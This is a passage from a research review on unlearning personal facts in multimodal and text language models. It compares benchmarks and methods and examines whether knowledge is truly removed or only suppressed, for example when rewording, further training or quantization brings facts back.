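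Unlearning with images carried over to text better than the reverse. Accuracy on text questions fell by 26 percent, with a drop of 22 points on the target facts and 12.5 points on the retained facts. The asymmetry also appeared in the larger Qwen3-VL-32B. There, a lighter version of NPO that trains small add-on matrices cut accuracy on image questions by 8 percent when unlearning used text, and accuracy on text questions by 17 percent when it used images.

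Rewording the question brought some facts back even when the type of input stayed the same, and accuracy fell least on two-step questions. But a model can guess some of these answers, and UNLINK-VL has no reference model for estimating how many, because the facts come from the models' original training.

Liu, Chen and colleagues give the example of Taylor Swift's birthplace, West Reading in Pennsylvania. After text-only unlearning with NPO, the model responds that it doesn't know the exact location when the question names her, but it answers "West Reading" when shown her photograph and asked where the person was born. After unlearning with images, it declines to answer either question.

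### When unlearning with images only hides the face

Other experiments on unlearning with images had less favourable results. In *PPU-Bench*, Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested facts about 500 public figures that the models already knew. They applied gradient difference to Qwen3-VL-8B to make it forget 30 percent of these people completely. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions with a photograph fell from 60.4 to 14.0 percent, but accuracy on the same questions in text rose slightly, from 60.0 to 62.3 percent. Gemma3-12B showed the same pattern. Guang and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly suppress the model's recognition of the person and leave the facts intact.

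*PULSE* (2025) reports a milder version of this result. Accuracy fell from 78.0 to 9.6 percent on image questions and from 76.8 to 35.2 percent on text questions. Training could lower the image scores simply by damaging the model's ability to recognize the subject. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) tested four recent models without any unlearning. Most of their errors on image questions came from mistaking the subject for something else, and they answered most of those questions correctly once they had the name.

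The result depends on what the model is trained to forget. Guang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B to forget only the sensitive facts about each person and keep the rest. Here, gradient difference lowered accuracy on the sensitive facts from 65.3 to 34.8 percent with a photograph and from 60.2 to 31.2 percent without one. The model could no longer meet the training goal by failing to recognise the face, because it still had to answer other questions about the same person from the photograph. This probably shifted the changes towards the model's knowledge of the sensitive facts.

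How far forgetting carries over also depends on the method. With NPO, the method in the UNLINK-VL example, it carried over partially in PPU-Bench's complete deletions too. The word-overlap score of the model's free answers fell by 66 percent with a photograph and by 18 percent without one. Gradient difference includes training on a retain set, which may help it confine the change to image questions.

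### Why harmful content and facts give different results

For harmful content, text unlearning carried over to images almost completely, while image unlearning carried over to text less well. For facts, text unlearning hardly carried over to images. The most likely explanation is that suppressing a kind of behaviour is a different task from erasing a fact that the model can retrieve from a person's name or face. This is an inference, since none of these studies ran both tasks on the same model with the same method.

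Harmful requests share features that a model can detect in both text and images, so it can learn to refuse them all without losing any knowledge. Balaji and colleagues found signs of this in LLaVA. Text unlearning cut the model's rate of failing to refuse harmful image inputs from 86 to 1 percent, but its internal representations of those inputs hardly changed, with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical. The researchers conclude that unlearning moved the model's boundary between answering and refusing.

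A birthplace offers no such shortcut, because the model has to connect a particular person with a particular town. It may also make that connection at different stages for names and faces. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) cites evidence that language models do important parts of factual recall in their early layers. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) finds that the crucial information from an image reaches the rest of the question only in the middle layers. Text unlearning might therefore change early processing that the model does not use when it answers from a photograph. Timing cannot be the full explanation, though, because in the 2024 experiments the performance gap between image and text questions was no smaller for subjects that the model identified early.

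The results for LLMU also suggest that what is being unlearned matters more than the method. Chakraborty and colleagues used almost the same loss on text, and it removed most harmful answers to images. On CLEAR, applying LLMU to text did not reduce the model's knowledge about the authors in pictures. Dontsov and colleagues similarly object that the earlier work's datasets test whether a model suppresses harmful output, not whether it has lost specific knowledge.

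The results may also differ because the harmful-content studies used older models than UNLINK-VL and scored refusals and harmful answers rather than correct facts. An experiment that gave one model both tasks, with the same loss and similar amounts of data, could separate these explanations.

### Other ways to reach the same person

Names and faces are not the only routes to somebody's details. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) created 60 invented people, each with face pictures, fingerprints, documents, personal details and relationships to others. They fine-tuned models on direct questions about these people, then tested unlearning with four measures:

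- **Attribute access:** whether the model gives a personal detail when the question supplies the name, a face or a fingerprint.
- **Identity access:** whether it names the person from a detail, a document or a picture.
- **Identity binding:** whether it confirms that two pieces of evidence, such as two photographs, belong to the same person.
- **Identity reconstruction:** whether it can combine clues, such as a relationship and a job, to work out who somebody is or how people are related.

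The table gives the percentage of questions Qwen3-VL-4B answered correctly when the forget set was five of the 60 people. MMUnlearner, the method from Huo and colleagues' paper, changes only the weights most closely tied to the target, here within the language model.

| Model or method | Attribute access | Identity access | Identity binding | Identity reconstruction | Attribute access, people to keep |
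| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before learning the profiles | 10.5 | 20.9 | 0 | 24.4 | 9.5 |
| Original model | 98.6 | 70.0 | 100 | 71.1 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 80.0 | 68.2 | 100 | 77.8 | 88.7 |
| NPO | 97.1 | 70.0 | 100 | 68.9 | 100 |
| MMUnlearner | 44.8 | 49.1 | 100 | 75.6 | 93.7 |

NPO had almost no effect at these settings. MMUnlearner more than halved attribute access and preserved most of the model's knowledge of everyone else, but the model could still reconstruct identities from combined clues as well as before. On the 8B model, MMUnlearner reduced attribute access to 14.3 percent and reconstruction to 33.3 percent, close to the level before the model was trained on the profiles. However, it also reduced attribute access for people whose profiles were meant to be kept, from 100 to 64.0 percent.

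Sun and colleagues also warn that unlearning can make it easier to link evidence about a person, which they measure as identity binding. On the 2B model, MMUnlearner raised binding from 42.5 to as much as 92.5 percent for the people to be forgotten. But the correct answer to every binding question is yes, so a model that answers yes more often scores higher even if it is no better at linking evidence. This may explain the increase, since binding also rose from 34.1 to 73.6 percent for the people who were not meant to be forgotten. On the 8B model, binding rose for the people to be forgotten and fell for the others, but the rise was only five questions out of 40.

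Sun and colleagues' comparison of forward and reverse questions is more convincing. They used person-detail pairs for which the original 4B model could both give the detail when asked about the person and name the person when given the detail. After unlearning with MMUnlearner, the model still gave the detail for 40 percent of these pairs and named the person for all of them. For the 8B model, the figures were 4 and 60 percent. Some other models showed the opposite pattern, so a deletion test has to include questions in both directions.

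## Whether the knowledge is removed or only suppressed

Whether unlearning removes a fact or only suppresses it matters for privacy because anyone can download the weights of many multimodal language models, examine them and train them further. The EDPB expects regulators to take this direct access into account.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal exactly. For example, nobody could guess whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the year if the resulting weights would have been the same had the other year been the true one, apart from random variation in training. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one quantity from knowing another.

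Researchers cannot check this condition directly on a large model, so they use progressively deeper tests. A model fails a test only if it shows more knowledge than the reference model would.

| Test | What failing shows | What passing leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | The model still gives the fact in ordinary answers | Another wording may bring the fact out |
| Reworded question or new photograph | Unlearning covered one form of the question, not the fact | The model may refuse but still rate the correct answer as likely |
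| Probability of the correct answer | The model still favours the answer, whatever it outputs | Late layers may mask what earlier layers compute |
| Internal states | The model still represents the fact while it processes the question | The weights may encode the fact in a way the test misses |
| Further training that leaves out the tested fact | The weights still held the fact | The training may not have undone the way the model hid it |

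Rewording the prompts was enough to bring back some facts on UNLINK-VL. A model can also retain knowledge that is hard to detect in its internal activations. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work on RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on harmful prompts. Probes, which are small classifiers used to read a fact from those activations, found little in the unlearned models, but other researchers still got the models to produce the knowledge.

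### FIUBench and the membership test

Of the three benchmarks from 2024, FIUBench put the most emphasis on knowledge that a model no longer shows in its answers. In *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave 400 synthetic faces invented identities, with personal details, health records and criminal histories, and wrote 20 questions about each. They paired the faces with the health and criminal records at random so that a model could not infer a diagnosis from a face. They then fine-tuned two models on the data and had them forget 5 percent of the people.

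The membership inference test estimates whether a text was in a model's training data. A text the model has trained on rarely contains tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, so the test takes the K percent of an answer's tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages the logarithms of those probabilities. With K at 20 and a ten-token answer, only the two least likely tokens count. Probabilities of 0.5 for both would suggest that the answer was in the training data, while probabilities of 0.01 would suggest that it was not.

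The table shows results for the smaller model, LLaVA-Phi-mini-3B. The first two columns of numbers give the percentage of keywords from the correct answers that appear in the model's answers. The last column gives GPT-4o mini's score out of 100 for answers about the people the model should remember.

| Model or method | Keywords, original questions | Keywords, reworded questions | Membership score | Answers about people to keep |
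| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 13.3 | 14.7 | 12.3 | 83.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 14.0 | 15.4 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Gradient difference | 18.9 | 19.0 | 12.6 | 37.1 |
| KL minimisation | 41.2 | 46.8 | 42.1 | 56.7 |
| Training to refuse | 6.9 | 6.8 | 64.2 | 33.6 |

The model trained to refuse outputs fewer keywords than the reference model, which sometimes guesses correctly, but its membership score is five times as high. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B showed the same pattern. It output 0.3 percent of keywords but had a membership score of 42.3, against 12.2 for its reference model. Ma and colleagues conclude that training to refuse cannot truly remove the knowledge.

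Gradient ascent matches the reference model on all three measures of forgetting, but it scores only 10.0 on the people the model should remember. It has probably removed or blocked most of what the model learned about everyone, so the match is poor evidence that it removed only the targeted knowledge.

According to the paper, the membership test scores the "generated answer", which could mean the correct answer that GPT-4o wrote for the dataset or the tested model's own output. If it means the model's output, a confident refusal would also score high, and the score of 64.2 would be weak evidence about whether the model still knows the private records.

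A low membership score does not prove that knowledge has been removed. When Ma and colleagues used gradient difference to update only the projector, the score fell to 12.6, almost the same as the reference model's. The language model's weights had not changed, so any records stored there were still intact.

### Correct answers that a model still rates as likely

An experiment on text-only models avoids the ambiguity in the membership score by measuring the probability of the correct answer. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B to reply "I don't know" to questions about 5 percent of TOFU's authors, while also training it on the retain set. The trained model's answers had a word-overlap score of 36.6, below the reference model's 39.6, but it gave the correct answers an average probability of 87.1 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for the reference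 model. When the questions were reworded, the probabilities were 65.4 and 12.3 percent.

A model can refuse to answer and still score 87 percent because this probability is a geometric mean over the answer's tokens, and the model predicts each token after seeing the correct ones before it. For the model to refuse, only the beginning of the answer has to become unlikely. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 6 percent and the rest nearly 100 percent. The mean is then about 87 percent, even though the model would rarely start the answer on its own.

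Wang, Jing and colleagues also tracked the rank of the correct answer's first key token through the layers of a model after gradient ascent. The token rose sharply in the middle layers, which they take as evidence that the fact survives there. But the correct answer still ranked high in the final layers, so the model had not clearly suppressed the fact. Stronger evidence would come from a model whose final probabilities match the reference model's but whose middle layers still rank the correct answer high.

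In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) audited unlearned text models using several methods to draw out residual knowledge. The largest rise in word-overlap score, measured from 0 to 1, was in a version of Llama-3-8B trained to refuse questions about 30 well-known people. Its score rose from 0.456 to 0.805 in the most successful audit, about the same as its 0.794 before unlearning. The score of a publicly released model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books rose from 0.568 to 0.779, compared with 0.973 before unlearning. This result is based on 35 questions, chosen because the original and unlearned models differed on them. The selection favours questions that the unlearned model got wrong the first time, so some improvement on a second attempt is likely by chance.

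The changes on TOFU were smaller. The score of a model trained to refuse questions about 5 percent of the authors rose from 0.21 to at most 0.32, compared with 0.73 for the original model. For NPO on the 10 percent set, the score rose from 0.13 to 0.19. The scores after the increase are the best of seven audits, so they are slightly inflated. The paper's main results have no reference model, so part of each score may come from guessing.

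### Knowledge that comes back from the weights

Two studies from October 2024 gave stronger evidence that text models keep what they appear to forget. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested models fine-tuned on news articles or the Harry Potter books. They examined the effect of quantization, a routine way to save memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. After unlearning with methods designed to preserve their other abilities, the models kept an average of 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83 percent after quantization to 4 bits.

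Quantization to 4 bits can undo unlearning because it rounds the weights coarsely. Quantization to N bits rounds each weight to the nearest value on a grid whose spacing is the largest weight divided by 2^(N−1). If the largest weight is 200, the grid values are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.6 apart at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 5 to 9. At 4 bits both values round to 0, which erases the change, while at 8 bits they round to different values. Unlearning methods usually make very small changes to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and 4-bit rounding undoes many of them, but quantization to 8 bits had little effect.

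Unlearning with gradient ascent and a KL term reduced the model's overlap with the text of the books from 99.8 to 13.0, but 4-bit quantization raised it to 75.6. In the reference model, which had never trained on the books, quantization lowered the overlap from 14.3 to 13.6, which shows that the recovery depends on earlier training. Zhang and colleagues also tried larger changes to selected parts of the model, which generally made the forgetting more resistant to quantization. When they combined this with gradient difference, though, the model's score on a test of general factual knowledge fell from 6.7 to 0.

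To test whether further training restores unlearned facts, Deeb and Roger split a set of them in two, retrained the model on one part and tested it on the other. The facts were independent, so learning that one event happened in 1912 would not help a model date another. Any recovery beyond guessing therefore had to come from information still in the weights. They calculated the recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

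For facts from the models' original training, Deeb and Roger found a recovery rate of at least 88 percent with all three unlearning methods they tried, at settings that reduced accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5 percent. Much of the recovery persisted even when they allowed a larger loss of accuracy. They also built a model in which they knew the facts were only hidden, and retraining raised its accuracy from 35 to 83 percent. The retraining test can therefore detect suppression, although they warn that it might miss facts hidden separately in different places in a model.

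Results were better for facts added by fine-tuning. After the models learned randomly generated birthdays and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was below 35 percent for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it was still high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2 percent accuracy after the same retraining, so models unlearned with the two better methods may have been doing little more than guessing.

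A high TOFU score therefore does not show that the knowledge has been removed. Forget quality can detect a model that refuses to answer but still favours the correct answer, but it cannot detect knowledge that further training or quantization would restore. TOFU also teaches models about its fictitious authors by fine-tuning, as MLLMU-Bench, CLEAR and FIUBench do with their invented people, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts learned this way may be easier to remove. A method could remove the invented facts in these benchmarks but only suppress facts about a real person learned from the original training data. Fine-tuned knowledge is not always easy to remove, however, since Zhang and colleagues had also fine-tuned their models on the material that came back.

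### Internal states in multimodal models

*Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (Patil et al., 2024) applies some of the deeper tests to multimodal models. Its dataset, UnLOK-VQA, contains 500 combinations of an image, a question and an answer, which the paper uses to test methods for deleting one answer at a time. Each item includes altered images and reworded questions to check whether the deletion holds in other forms, and related images and questions to check whether it has damaged nearby knowledge. Some tests use only the model's answers, while others also use its internal workings.

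Patil and colleagues found that attempts to recover the answer succeeded more often when they used image and text together than when they used only one. Larger models resisted recovery better. The best defence removed information about the answer from the model's internal states, which reduced the success rate of the combined attempts to 15.7 percent. This supports working on internal states instead of only training the model to give another reply, but some attempts still succeeded, and a stronger recovery method might succeed more often.

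In July 2026, Li, Zhu and colleagues reported in *POPS* that they had raised an unlearned model's accuracy on MLLMU-Bench from 40.2 to 42.9 percent. The model had scored 43.5 percent before unlearning, so they recovered 82 percent of a loss of only 3.3 points.

### Newer methods and the tests they passed

Some newer methods are more robust. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) change only the image encoder and projector. They train the model to fail image questions about the chosen people, and add a loss that keeps the projector's output for pictures of other people close to the original model's. On MLLMU-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on image questions fell from 45.8 to 29.8 percent for the forget set, close to the 25 percent of random guessing, and hardly changed for the retain set, going from 45.2 to 45.0 percent.

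After the unlearned model was trained on 20 percent of the forgotten image data, its accuracy on the forget set's image questions rose only from 29.3 to 30.6 percent, while the accuracy of a model unlearned with MMUnlearner rose from 29.1 to 37.4 percent. This is good evidence that the first model's link from face to facts was hard to restore with that amount of data.

The method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and aims to preserve what the model can answer from text, so the result is not evidence that the facts themselves are gone. The main experiments also do not test reworded questions, the probability of the correct answer or internal states.

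*AIM*, from August 2026, changes only the image encoder. It first finds a pattern that, when added to a photograph of the person, makes the model respond that it doesn't know. It then trains the encoder to produce the same internal features from the photograph alone. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on ReMem, where the original model had learned the facts well.

| Measure | Forget 5%: before | After | Forget 10%: before | After |
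| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact facts, people to forget | 93.3 | 30.0 | 91.7 | 38.3 |
| Exact facts, new images and reworded questions | 92.9 | 45.2 | 94.0 | 35.1 |
| Exposure | 56.9 | 54.4 | 69.1 | 63.9 |
| Exact facts, people to keep | 100.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 78.8 |

The forgetting mostly extends to new photographs and wordings, but the model also loses more than a fifth of the facts about the people it should remember. The 5 percent result is based on only one of ReMem's 20 people.

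Exposure, the ranking measure from ReMem, barely changes. The team suggests that limiting the size of the updates to protect facts about other people may keep the forgetting shallow. That may be right, but exposure is a weak test here, because the original model scored only 56.9 on the 5 percent set, not far above random ranking, even though it answered 93.3 percent of the questions correctly.

*AIM* also still worked when the photographs were changed slightly, such as by blur or compression. The paper acknowledges that the method leaves text-side knowledge in place and that the experiments do not cover broader attacks through prompts or across images and text. It reports no attempt to restore the facts by further training.

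Steering a model at run time suppresses knowledge without removing it. *MLLMEraser* leaves every weight unchanged and, when a question concerns the forget set, adds a vector to the model's internal activations that pushes the answer towards a refusal. The paper lists being "reversible" as an advantage, and an operator may well want to undo a mistaken deletion. But anyone who runs the same weights without the steering gets the original model back, which is a problem for someone who wants their data erased.
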